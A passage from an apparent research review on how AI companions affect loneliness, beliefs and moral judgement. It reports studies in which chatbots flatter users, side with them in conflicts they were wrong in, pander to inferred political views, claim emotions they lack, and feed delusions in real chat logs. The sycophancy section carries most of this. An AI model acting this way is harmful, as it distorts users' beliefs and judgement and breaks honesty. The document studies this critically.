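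*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), by Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, is the longest study of use that people chose themselves. It surveyed more than 2,000 adults over a year. When Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, an increase in social chatbot use predicted an increase in loneliness. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

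The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* adds that the participants lived in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, and answered four surveys. In it, Dunn said the surprising part was the possibility that chatbots make loneliness worse. The evidence for this depends on the single question and, according to the paper, should be treated with caution because the analysis was exploratory. Following the same people helps to show which change came first, but something else, such as a divorce, could still have caused both. Loneliness is also only indirectly related to whom people would rather confide in, since someone who feels lonely might still want to tell everything to a friend.

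The age of the models also adds uncertainty. The month-long trial and all five studies by Ibrahim and colleagues used GPT-4o, and Chandra's participants used products available in mid-2024. Shi and colleagues got similar results from GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6, which they tested in spring 2026, so the immediate effect doesn't depend on one model. A current companion with a voice, a persona and months of memories could still have a larger effect than any of the systems in these trials.

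### Drift or ordinary learning?

Suppose a man has never thought of discussing his marriage with an AI. He tries it, finds it more helpful than he expected, and does it again. His preference has changed, but he has also learned something, and there seems to be no more reason to worry about him than about someone who tries a new doctor and likes her.

Much of the evidence fits the idea that people are learning from experience. Many of Chandra's participants had expected little or no emotional intelligence from an AI and revised their opinion upwards. In the five-minute experiments, people changed their minds about whichever partner they got, human or AI. Learning of this kind should also level off once people know what an AI can do. In the three-week trial, the difference appeared early and stayed steady, which looks more like learning than like a change that keeps building.

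But people can learn whether they enjoy a conversation without learning whether it helps them. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial with 296 first-semester students. For two weeks, each student either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. Yet in the experiments by Shi and colleagues, people who had asked for an AI enjoyed it more than a human stranger. A student who chose by enjoyment alone might well pick the chatbot, even though it helped less.

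*Confiding in AI* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, looked for the same mismatch in the conversations of 52 people from the Replika trial. How much they liked the chatbot did not correlate with their well-being. A study this small could easily have missed a weak correlation but would probably have detected a strong one.

Learning can also go wrong if people stop collecting evidence about the alternative. In the five-minute experiments, some people who had asked for an AI got a human instead, which made them more likely to choose a human next time. Outside an experiment, they would have got the AI and missed that conversation. A person who confides in a companion every evening keeps learning about the companion but relies on increasingly old evidence about how a friend would react. If their view of friends is too pessimistic, nothing corrects it. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence,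 because earlier choices shape later ones. It could turn a reasonable first impression into a lasting preference, even if the companion never exaggerated or flattered.

A trial could test whether a growing preference for confiding in an AI is ordinary learning or value drift. Researchers would have people confide in an AI for several months, then ask a randomly chosen half of them to take their problems to a friend for a few weeks instead. If good conversations with friends brought their preference back towards people, they would still be learning in the ordinary way. If they still preferred the AI after those conversations, and months after they had stopped using it, the change would be much closer to value drift.

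## Is the cause warmth, memory or simply repeated use?

Trials of confiding in AI mostly compare whole experiences, such as a month of personal conversations with ChatGPT. But a companion has several features that could each change its user. It is warm, it may remember earlier conversations, its user may have designed its character, and people use it repeatedly. If memory causes most of the change, developers could limit what a companion stores. If repeated use is enough, a plain assistant would carry much the same risk as a product sold for romance.

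### Adjusting warmth by degrees

Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector to vary the chatbot's warmth in the month-long trial that compared five versions of one model. Putting "be friendly" in the chatbot's instructions is the simplest way to make it warmer, but it is hard to increase warmth in even steps this way, and users can undo it by asking for a different manner.

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, which it transforms in a series of layers before producing each word. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add at one of those layers. To find a suitable one, the team collected thousands of pairs of replies, in which one reply sought a relationship with the user and the other avoided it. They then adjusted the vector until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. In symbols,

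steered numbers = original numbers + λ × vector

where λ (lambda) is the dose. The five versions had doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and at 0 the model was simply Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The doses were hard to override. When simulated users asked a strongly steered model to act more like a close friend or more like a tool, its score for relationship-seeking moved by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. Models that relied on written instructions moved by about four points.

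Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The typical 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as Llama with a dose of 0.28, so ordinary assistants already fall in the warmer half of the range the trial covered. Scores had been rising by almost a point a year on the ten-point scale.

The vector that makes the model warmer also makes it more sycophantic. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5. These doses are outside the range used in the trial, but participants with a warmer AI probably also had a more agreeable one. Agreement alone makes people slightly more inclined to seek an AI's advice, so some of the apparent effect of warmth may be due to sycophancy.

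### What a month of warmth changed

The trial also randomly assigned half of the participants to discuss emotional and personal topics and the other half to debate UK policy. Separately, it gave half of the participants an AI that remembered earlier conversations. The table shows some of the differences at the end of the month or averaged over it, in points on scales from 0 to 100. "Warmer" compares the two versions with positive doses to the two with negative doses.

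| Outcome | Warmer AI | Personal topics |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the AI engaging | +7.4 | No clear difference |
| Feels understood by the AI | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Sees the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| Thinks AI assistants seem conscious | +11.0 | +5.4 |
| Comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Relies on the AI | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

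Warmth mainly changed how people saw the AI, while personal topics had more effect on how much they relied on it. Topic also mattered slightly more than warmth for whether people wanted AI companionship in future. This fits the month-long ChatGPT trial, where discussing a non-personal topic every day did not make people more inclined to confide in a chatbot. Some of the difference in reliance is unsurprising, though, because a conversation about one's marriage gives more advice to act on than a debate about UK policy.

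The 5.8-point difference for future companionship takes account of people's pre-trial estimates of how likely they were to seek it. The difference is small, and comparing the versions can't show whether the warmer ones made AI companionship more attractive or the colder ones put people off.

Attachment, engagement and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a moderate dose of warmth, around 0.5, and were lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people recoil when an AI expresses too much emotion or claims too many human experiences. *CompanionSim* (2026) found that companion-like behaviour did not make chatbots seem significantly more humanlike or win more emotional trust, and that what it calls "user relationship claims" consistently lowered people's ratings. Frequent AI users gave chatbots higher ratings for likeability, humanlikeness and trust, but they may use AI often because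 they already like it.

### Wanting the AI more while liking it less

In the first conversation, participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people became a little bored with the warmer versions and grew to like the colder ones a little more. They never found the warmer versions significantly more helpful. Developers who ask people to rate an AI after one conversation will therefore overestimate how much those people will enjoy its warmth a month later.

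Attachment, by contrast, rose by about two points a week on average, and faster with the warmer versions. It was measured by participants' weekly agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". But their sense that the AI understood them fell by 1.7 points a week, whereas it grew in the three-week trial of sycophantic advice. The two trials used different models and topics, so it isn't clear which result is more typical of companions.

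Kirk and colleagues interpret their result using a distinction from addiction research between "liking", the pleasure something gives, and "wanting", the drive to seek it out. The two normally go together, but smokers can crave cigarettes long after they stop enjoying them. In the trial, 23% of participants showed this pattern. Their sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose, while their ratings of how likeable and engaging the AI was fell. For 45%, both sadness and ratings rose.

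To show how much warmth contributed, the researchers calculated a number needed to harm, which is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one extra person to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (share affected with exposure − share affected without it)

The share of people with the pattern was about four percentage points higher with warmer versions of the AI than with colder ones, or one additional person in every 23. The difference was the same for personal topics compared with political ones. Among people who had both a warm AI and personal topics, the combination closest to using a companion, the share was about nine percentage points higher than among those who had neither, or one additional person in every 11.

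"Harm" is a strong word for what the researchers measured. Sadness rose mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the AI, and people can be sad that something is ending without wanting it more than before. The main analysis also counts only the direction of each person's trend, not its size. So the 23% are not people with an addiction, and the figure of 11 is not the risk of becoming dependent on Replika.

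In a behavioural test at the end, participants could leave immediately or spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% chose to say goodbye. This rate did not differ significantly overall between warmer and colder versions of the AI. It was highest for a moderately warm version, but also high for the coldest. People who had talked to the AI for a month had twice the odds of saying goodbye as people in the separate single-session trial, though this comparison was not randomised.

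The month of conversations did not make people noticeably better or worse off. Emotional health was the same with warmer and colder versions, and social health differed by only 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. A warmer AI did improve people's mood immediately after a conversation, by about 2.5 points, but the effect shrank over the month. People who discussed personal topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy (0.06 standard deviations). Kirk and colleagues think the personal-topics group may have missed a benefit rather than suffered direct harm.

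Participants were paid to come back every weekday, so the trial can't show whether warmth would have brought them back without payment. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*, studied this with 9,586 new users of Agnes AI, a general-purpose chatbot. For 18 days, the platform gave a random half of them a warm, empathetic persona and the others a concise, neutral one, using the same underlying model. The warm persona led to 24% more exchanges and 8% more sessions. Among users who opened with a social message, before seeing either persona, it increased later sessions by 49%.

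The effect on the number of sessions grew over the 18 days, whereas the novelty of a warm AI was wearing off in the month-long trial. Both findings can hold if people keep returning to something they enjoy less, but Li and colleagues measured use, not enjoyment. The neutral persona was also briefer, which may have given people less to reply to. One of the researchers works for the company that runs the platform and benefits from more use, though the team also warns that extra conversations cost money and don't always produce anything.

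### Changed beliefs about AI consciousness

Of the outcomes measured in the month-long trial, beliefs about AI consciousness come closest to a change in how people see the world. Kirk and colleagues asked participants whether AI assistants seem conscious, and separately whether they really are conscious, have emotions, are aware of their own existence, and feel pleased or hurt. On the second set of questions, people who had used a warmer version scored 4.9 points higher out of 100. Most participants still believed AI is not truly conscious.

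The warmer versions voiced emotions and described experiences they had never had, so participants spent a month reading false testimony. They then drew conclusions from it about AI assistants in general, although they had talked to only one, which researchers had altered. Nobody set out to persuade them that AI is conscious, and they didn't choose to change their minds. Their change of view meets most of the definition of value drift, but it isn't known whether the change lasted.

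People who had a single session showed no such effect (0.9 points, which could easily be chance). Kirk and colleagues conclude that changing beliefs about AI as a whole takes repeated conversations. But they questioned the single-session group a month after its conversation and the other group on its last day of use. One conversation may have changed people's beliefs, and the change may have worn off by then. If so, the effect of a month's use might fade as well. To find out, the researchers would have to question both groups immediately after their last conversation and again a month later.

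### What memory and profiles add

Memory made little difference in the month-long trial. Participants noticed it, rating the AI's memory of earlier conversations at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 when it had none. But memory did not make the AI more engaging or likeable, and it did not affect well-being. It made people see the AI as slightly more of a friend (3.0 points) and made AI assistants seem slightly more conscious (4.5 points). One reason for the small effects may be that people mistake warmth for memory. Even among people whose AI remembered nothing, those with a warmer version thought it was much more personalised.

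In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) ran a trial focused mainly on personalisation. They asked 992 people to talk to an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's AI had no information about the user, the second group's received a growing summary of earlier conversations, and the third group's had a profile based on a long questionnaire about the user's personality, recent life events, hobbies, politics and values.

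Participants rated their closeness to the AI by choosing one of seven pictures of two overlapping circles, which represented themselves and the AI. Closeness rose by 0.15 steps per session in all three groups, or about 0.6 steps between the first day and the fifth. Neither memory nor a profile made a detectable difference, though people with a personalised AI noticed that it knew about them. The trial could have missed a modest effect, since its margin of error allows for memory to have added about a third of a step over the five days. A companion with months of memories might add more.

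Repeated use therefore seems to matter more than personalisation for closeness. The choice of topics may also have contributed to the rise in closeness. They begin with the qualities of an ideal relationship and end with an old hurt and a difficult conversation the user needs to have, and people may feel closer to anyone they tell about such things.

Personalisation affected some other outcomes, though not always in the direction critics would expect. After the first session, people in both personalised groups were less willing to act on the AI's advice than people in the group without personalisation. The memory group's AI had nothing to remember yet, so its memories can't have been the cause. From the start, the personalised versions also had different instructions, including one to match the user's tone and avoid escalating emotions. Later, disclosure of personal information increased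 faster in the memory group than in the group without personalisation, although people in the memory group didn't describe their conversations as more intimate.

### The missing group without an AI

Akbulut and colleagues' most striking claim is that participants' comfort with asking humans for personal advice fell over the five days in the memory group and in the group without personalisation, but not in the profile group. Participants rated how comfortable they would be asking an acquaintance, a friend, an expert and an AI, both before and after the five days. Relative to comfort with AI, the profile group ended 0.30 points more comfortable with experts than the group without personalisation, on a seven-point scale. The corresponding difference for friends, 0.25 points, was not quite significant.

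The researchers suggest that an AI with a ready-made profile feels like a machine, while one that recalls yesterday's conversation feels more like a person and so competes with human advisers. But comfort also fell in the group whose AI had no personalisation and recalled nothing. The main analysis also compares each personalised group only with the group without personalisation, so it is weak evidence that memory and profiles have different effects.

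All three groups used an AI. The trial had no group that reflected on the same topics without one, so it cannot show how much of the fall in comfort with human advisers was due to the AI. Comfort might also have fallen among people who spent the week writing in a diary about who drains their energy and who has hurt them. Answering the same questions twice can also change the answers. The researchers also changed one question, asking at the start about AI chatbots such as ChatGPT or Gemini and at the end about the chatbot participants had just used. People may have become comfortable with that chatbot without changing their minds about others.

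After five days, participants on average found it more acceptable for people in general to tell an AI intimate things (up by 0.74 points), be friends with one (0.47) and seek emotional care from one (0.45). These are large changes for so short a time, but here too there was no comparison group that didn't use an AI, so nobody can say how much of the change came from using one. Personalisation did not increase the change, and both personalised groups ended up slightly less accepting of seeking advice from AI than the group without personalisation.

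Akbulut and colleagues' opening questionnaire also asked participants how important values such as benevolence, tradition and independence were as guiding principles in their lives, and which considerations mattered to them in judging right and wrong. The researchers used the answers to write the profiles but did not ask the questions again, so the study could not show whether these deeper values changed. Five days would probably have been too short to see a change, but a longer trial could ask the same questions at the beginning and end.

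### Can a plain chatbot replace a companion?

If repeated use matters most, people should come to treat almost any chatbot as a companion. *How AI Companionship Develops* seems to support this. Its 110 participants, all Replika or Character.AI users, talked to an unfamiliar chatbot once a week for four weeks, and their views of it and of their own companion converged. The study compared these views on 22 measures, such as how intelligent each AI seemed and how attached participants were to it.

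The researchers say that 16 of the 22 measures converged, but the weekly ratings don't show a bond that grew steadily. After the first conversation, people already rated the new chatbot much like their own companion on most measures, probably because they brought their existing expectations with them. The gap widened in the second week and then narrowed, and by the fourth week many ratings were roughly back where they had started. The gap in attachment, for example, was 0.30 points at first, 0.79 in the second week and 0.24 in the fourth.

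Nine of the 22 measures still differed significantly at the end. People felt a less intense relationship with the new chatbot, told it less intimate things and expected to miss it less. They saw it as similar in many ways, but it had not replaced their companion. The least engaged participants were more likely to drop out, and only 84 remained in the fourth week, which may have made the recovery look stronger than it was.

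The researchers call the chatbot "generic", and it had no name, avatar or detailed personality, but its instructions described it as an AI companion that listens to people's stories, and it had access to earlier conversations. *How AI Companionship Develops* therefore shows that a chatbot doesn't need elaborate human features for people to respond to it as a companion, but it can't show that repeated use is enough without warmth or memory.

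### Does designing a companion strengthen its effect?

People tend to value things more when they have helped to make them. In 2012 Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely named this the IKEA effect. In their experiments, people who had assembled a storage box or folded an origami figure were willing to pay more for it than other people were, but not if they had failed to finish it. Similarly, a user who spends weeks writing a companion's history and correcting its manner might trust its opinions more because it feels partly hers.

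Some evidence for this comes from robots. TechRadar's *The IKEA effect* reports an experiment presented by Shyam Sundar, in which some people set up a small robot and others watched a researcher do it. Those who found the task difficult were less likely to rate the robot highly. *Can IKEA effect promote empathy for agents?* (2023) describes a study with a similar pattern. Setting up the robot improved people's opinion of it by giving them a sense of ownership and accomplishment, but the effort counteracted this improvement.

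A more recent study, *Vibe Interventions* (2026), tested AI-generated apps designed to help people change their behaviour. An app felt more like the user's own when the AI had tailored it to their profile. Letting users shape the app themselves made it more mentally demanding and lowered their sense of ownership. The study suggests that people take to something because they recognise themselves in it, not because they have worked on it. If that is also true of companions, one that adapts by itself might come to feel just as much the user's own as one the user wrote. However, an app is very different from a companion, and the profiles in the Google DeepMind trial did not make people feel closer to their AI.

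Experiments in which people customise chatbots are mostly short. In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), Ha and colleagues found that people enjoyed personas more, and engaged with them more, when they had put them together themselves from a menu of options. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues gave 60 people sliders for eight aspects of a chatbot's personality, including how subservient it was. Participants liked having this control and reported more trust in the chatbot. But the study took only about an hour, and because every participant had the sliders, it isn't clear how much the control itself contributed.

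*Tailoring Your AI Friend* has a better design. It randomly assigned 85 people to choose the name, gender and personality of a companion chatbot, and gave another 82 people chatbots that each matched one of those choices. Both groups therefore talked to the same range of characters, but only one group had chosen them. Choosing had positive indirect effects on enjoyment and on plans to use the chatbot again, meaning that it increased things such as people's sense of control, which in turn went with more enjoyment. The study randomly assigned choice but not sense of control, so this explanation is less certain than a direct difference between the groups would be. *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025) randomly varied whether 162 people created their companion's avatar, but the avatar is only a picture, and people talked to the companion for just ten minutes.

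No trial appears to have randomly assigned people to write their own companion's persona and then followed them for weeks or months, so whether designing a companion strengthens its influence or protects against it is untested. Comparing people who customise with people who don't would not answer the question, because the most committed users are probably the most likely to write long instructions.

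A trial could extend the method of *Tailoring Your AI Friend*. One group would write their own personas, and each person in a second group would receive a persona written by someone in the first. After several months, differences between the groups in beliefs, preferences or values would show the effect of writing the persona oneself. A third group with the developer's standard persona would show whether the persona's content also matters, since people may write companions that are more agreeable than the standard one.

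## Does agreement change beliefs and moral judgement?

A user can come to prefer a companion's company without changing her opinions about her sister, her politics or herself. Researchers have tested whether an AI's agreement changes such opinions, though mostly in single conversations. People who have just talked to an agreeable AI are surer of themselves than people whose AI disagreed with them, but the estimated effect of agreement depends on the comparison group.

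### Hearing that you were right

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults. The first two used four dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. Readers had ruled against the poster in each case, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Across 2,000 posts where readers had ruled against the poster, 11 AI models affirmed the poster's behaviour 51% of the time on average. Participants imagined being the poster and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the Reddit readers. In the third experiment, participants spent eight rounds of live chat discussing a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either affirmed or disapproved of their actions.

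Afterwards, participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The table shows how many points the affirming AI raised or lowered these ratings compared with the disapproving one.

| Experiment | People | In the right | Willing to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, reply in a warm or a machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
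| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they had experienced them and already had an opinion. An effect of a full point is still large for one conversation. But Cheng and colleagues had steered participants towards fairly minor conflicts in which it was unclear who was at fault, so that opinions could change. People may be harder to sway about a divorce they have been thinking over for years.

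Participants with the disapproving AI were also more likely to apologise or admit fault in messages to the other person in the conflict: 75% did so, compared with 50% of those with the affirming AI. Participants still rated the affirming replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the affirming AI 6 to 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

A friendly, human-sounding style didn't change how far people thought they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. This helps to separate the effects of agreement and warmth, which tend to go together in real companions. People trusted a reply less when it was labelled as AI rather than human, but it influenced them just as much. The effect was stronger among people who saw their adviser as objective, and participants often described sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". The Replika user who believed that her companion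 could "see both sides" may have been more easily influenced for that reason.

### Agreement compared with what?

All these figures compare an AI that affirms with one that disapproves. The gap between them has two parts:

affirming − disapproving = (affirming − neutral) + (neutral − disapproving)

In the live chat, people who talked to the affirming AI rated their own conduct 1.04 points higher than those who talked to the disapproving one. The affirming AI may have raised people's opinion of their conduct, or the disapproving AI may have lowered it while the affirming AI left it much the same. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group to tell these apart.

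The experiment on blame by Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one, so it measured only the effect of agreement. It found no increase in blame after a single conversation, and users of the sycophantic AI were no worse at taking the other person's perspective. The same team's three-week trial had similar results. People with a sycophantic AI felt more certain of their views than people whose AI challenged them, but not significantly more certain than people with a neutral one. Being challenged seems to have reduced certainty more than agreement increased it.

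There are two reasons not to conclude that agreement does nothing. First, the experiments measured different things. A man can feel more justified in having shouted at his brother without thinking any worse of him, so he might score higher on Cheng's measure and the same on Ibrahim's. Second, neutral replies are hard to write. People often took the ones Cheng's team tried as quiet approval. Ibrahim and colleagues removed affirming language from theirs, but a reply that sets out several options and objects to nothing may still sound like approval. If so, both AIs in Ibrahim's study might have shifted people by the same amount. Adding a group that discussed something unrelated would show whether that happened.

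The right comparison also depends on what the companion replaces. If a woman would otherwise have told a blunt friend about the quarrel, she loses the friend's criticism, and the difference between an affirming and a disapproving AI is a fair estimate of the effect of that loss. A neutral AI is a better comparison for someone who would have kept the quarrel to himself, because he had no criticism to lose.

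### Political opinions and self-regard

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, included a comparison group that talked about something else. Hedrih (2026) describes the method in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first of three experiments, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. It discussed gun control in its default manner with one group, validated the views of a second, questioned the views of a third, and talked about owning dogs and cats with a fourth. Participants rated their attitude to gun control, and their certainty about it, before and after the conversation. A second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

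Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable ones made them less so. Extremity here means distance from the middle of the scale in either direction, so it can rise as two sides move apart even if the average opinion stays the same.

In the third experiment, with 1,183 people, some versions of the chatbot supplied facts on the user's side, while others only validated the user's view. The one-sided facts drove the change in extremity and certainty, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This fits the toy model of drift, in which the AI moved its user only when it did more than mirror her. It may also help explain why Ibrahim and colleagues found no rise in blame, since a chatbot can add many new facts to an argument about gun control but has no information about a user's brother beyond what the user has typed.

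Rathje and colleagues also found that sycophantic chatbots inflated people's belief that they were better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. This result held up less well in the three-week trial, where people with a sycophantic AI rated themselves no more favourably against the average person than people with a neutral AI did (*d* = 0.06). They rated themselves slightly more favourably against particular people in their lives (*d* = 0.11), but this difference could easily be due to chance. The boost may fade with repetition, or a neutral AI may inflate people's self-image almost as much.

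The sycophantic chatbots made participants' views more extreme, but participants considered them unbiased and the disagreeable chatbots highly biased.

### How agreement can mislead a careful reasoner

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* that these effects don't require vanity or lazy thinking. They simulated a user who revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives.

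The simulated user starts out believing that vaccines are equally likely to be safe or dangerous. In the simulation, they are safe. In each round she voices an opinion, and if she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she has a 70% chance of saying so. The chatbot then looks at two new pieces of evidence and reports one. Each piece has a 60% chance of pointing to safety and a 40% chance of pointing to danger, and these chances would be reversed if vaccines were dangerous. An impartial chatbot picks one of the two pieces at random, while a sycophantic one picks whichever best supports the opinion she has just voiced.

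She believes the chatbot is impartial, so each report of danger multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, and each report of safety divides them by 1.5. To become 99% sure, she needs to hear 12 more reports of danger than of safety. If the chatbot really were impartial, fewer than one user in a hundred would ever be misled this way.

Suppose instead that the chatbot is always sycophantic but never lies. When she says "dangerous", it can back her up unless both pieces of evidence point to safety, so she hears a report of danger with probability 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. When she says "safe", it reports danger only if both pieces point that way, which has probability 0.4² = 0.16. If *p* is her current belief that vaccines are dangerous, then

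chance that the next report points to danger = 0.64*p* + 0.16(1 − *p*) = 0.16 + 0.48*p*

At the start, when *p* is 0.5, this comes to 40%, the same as with an impartial chatbot, so the sycophantic chatbot doesn't tend to push her towards the false belief. But the chance grows as she becomes more worried, and it passes 50% once *p* is above about 0.71. Three more reports of danger than of safety are enough to take her there. After that, true reports from the sycophantic chatbot will on average move her further from the truth, whereas those from an impartial source would tend to bring her back.

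The team ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. When the chatbot could invent evidence and was sycophantic in every reply, half the users became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. Restricting the chatbot to true reports made this rarer but did not prevent it. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in a tenth of its replies misled more users than an impartial one.

Warning users also helped, but it didn't eliminate the problem. In another version, the user knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and judged how sycophantic it was from its replies. She went wrong much less often, especially when the chatbot flattered her so constantly that she could easily tell. She had more trouble with a chatbot that stuck to the truth, probably because selective use of facts is harder to detect than made-up claims. Kartik Chandra and colleagues point out that two men whose delusions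 made the news did come to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy, but carried on regardless.

The simulated user is worse off than most people, who can look things up and talk to others who disagree with them, because she has no other source of information. The argument also works best for questions that evidence can settle, such as whether vaccines are safe. Evidence can only partly settle how much a person owes a difficult sister. A companion could distort the facts behind a user's judgement on that question without changing her view of what sisters owe each other.

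Real chatbots seem to tailor what they tell people. *AI Pandering* (2026) is an audit of ChatGPT and Grok in which AI-powered testers played people of different political leanings without stating their ideology. It reports that both chatbots adapted to the leanings they inferred, in conversations on immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. Some experimental evidence also supports an effect on users. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to work out a rule behind sequences of numbers. Those who used GPT with its default behaviour became 5.4 points more confident between the first round and the third (*d* = 0.24). People who saw random sequences encountered numbers that fitted the true rule but not their own guess, whereas users of a sycophantic AI did not.

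### What the records of real conversations contain

Researchers can't ethically try to make people deluded, so the evidence on severe cases comes from chat logs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users, most of them exchanged with GPT-4o. The users or their families had reported psychological harm. Some answered a public call for volunteers, some came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation, and journalists referred others. The team left out logs that showed no sign of delusion.

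Several users believed they had made great scientific discoveries, such as faster-than-light travel. One began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a fictional character. One of the 19 users died by suicide.

More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy. In 37.5% of them, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or to what they were discussing, for example by telling one person that an idea could become "multibillion-dollar IP". But the total also includes messages that summed up what the user had just said (36.3%), which is a normal part of good listening. An AI model labelled the messages, and its labels agreed only moderately well with those of human readers.

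With such a sample, Moore and colleagues can describe what happens in a delusional spiral but not how often one occurs. They had no logs from similar users who came to no harm, so they cannot tell whether these chatbots were unusually sycophantic. They also cannot determine from the logs how many of the users would have developed delusions anyway.

A random sample gives a better idea of how common such conversations are. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) sampled 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer app. AI classifiers rated each conversation for three risks: that the user would form a distorted picture of reality, hand over moral judgements to the AI, or let it make decisions and write messages that ought to express the user's own values. The researchers call these risks "disempowerment potential" because a conversation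 can carry them without harm following.

The most common severe risk was of a distorted picture of reality, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases of handing over moral judgement, such as a user saying they trusted only the AI's ethical guidance, were rarer but still occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

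When users risked a distorted picture of reality, it was usually because Claude had validated what they already believed, and seldom because it had made things up. When users left moral judgements to Claude, it typically judged someone who wasn't there, calling partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and telling users to leave them. Users asked questions like "am I wrong?" and rarely disputed the answer. Distorted beliefs tended to escalate during a conversation, but reliance on Claude's moral judgements mostly stayed level.

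The team also looked for signs of resulting harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In another 0.018%, users had typically sent a message that the AI had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no case in which a user's value judgements had clearly become distorted.

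That last result is weaker evidence against value drift than it seems. The method could detect a distorted value judgement only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation, and a gradual change is hard to notice in oneself. The study also counted conversations rather than people, so a rate of one in 1,300 could mean that many users have one bad conversation every few years, or that a few users have them every night. Companion users may be at higher risk than average, since signs of harm were more common among people strongly attached to the AI.

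Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with at least moderate risk than to others. They also rated conversations unusually positively when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, but not when they had acted against their own values. Among more than 500,000 rated conversations, risky ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. Newer models may have contributed, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or different people may have started giving ratings.

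### Moral and political values over months

The evidence therefore covers immediate shifts of opinion and rare, severe delusions much better than it covers ordinary long-term use, such as talking to an agreeable companion every evening for a year without ever coming close to a delusion. None of the experiments on political attitudes or conflicts checked a month later whether opinions had gone back to where they started. Ibrahim and colleagues ran the first randomised trial to follow users of sycophantic AI over time, and it lasted three weeks. In May 2026 they still regarded it as an open question whether such effects grow or level off over months or years.

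The trials are limited in what they measured as well as in how long they ran. The three-week trial found no difference in intellectual humility, but people can be humble about their opinions and still change them. The month-long trial that varied warmth found a change in beliefs about AI consciousness, but these are beliefs about facts rather than values. To find out whether political views harden, researchers could ask users of agreeable and neutral companions the questions about extremity and certainty from Rathje's experiments every month for a year.

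Cheng and colleagues asked people to judge their own side of a real or imagined conflict, where agreement may only give them a better excuse and leave their moral values unchanged. A woman who cancels dinner at the last minute and is told she was right to look after herself may think better of her own conduct but still mind when friends do it to her. If her standards had changed, she would also be more forgiving of a stranger who cancelled on someone else. To help distinguish self-justification from a change in what people think they owe each other, researchers could ask users to judge other people's quarrels before they start using a companion and again many months later.

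## When a changed preference counts as harm

Suppose better trials led everyone to agree that a year with a companion makes people a little less keen to see their friends and a little happier to stay in. Some would call this harm, while others would say that these people had found something they liked more. Another trial would not end the argument, because the disagreement is about whether to judge the change by the preferences people had before they met the companion or by the ones they have now.

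### Why neither the earlier nor the later self can simply decide

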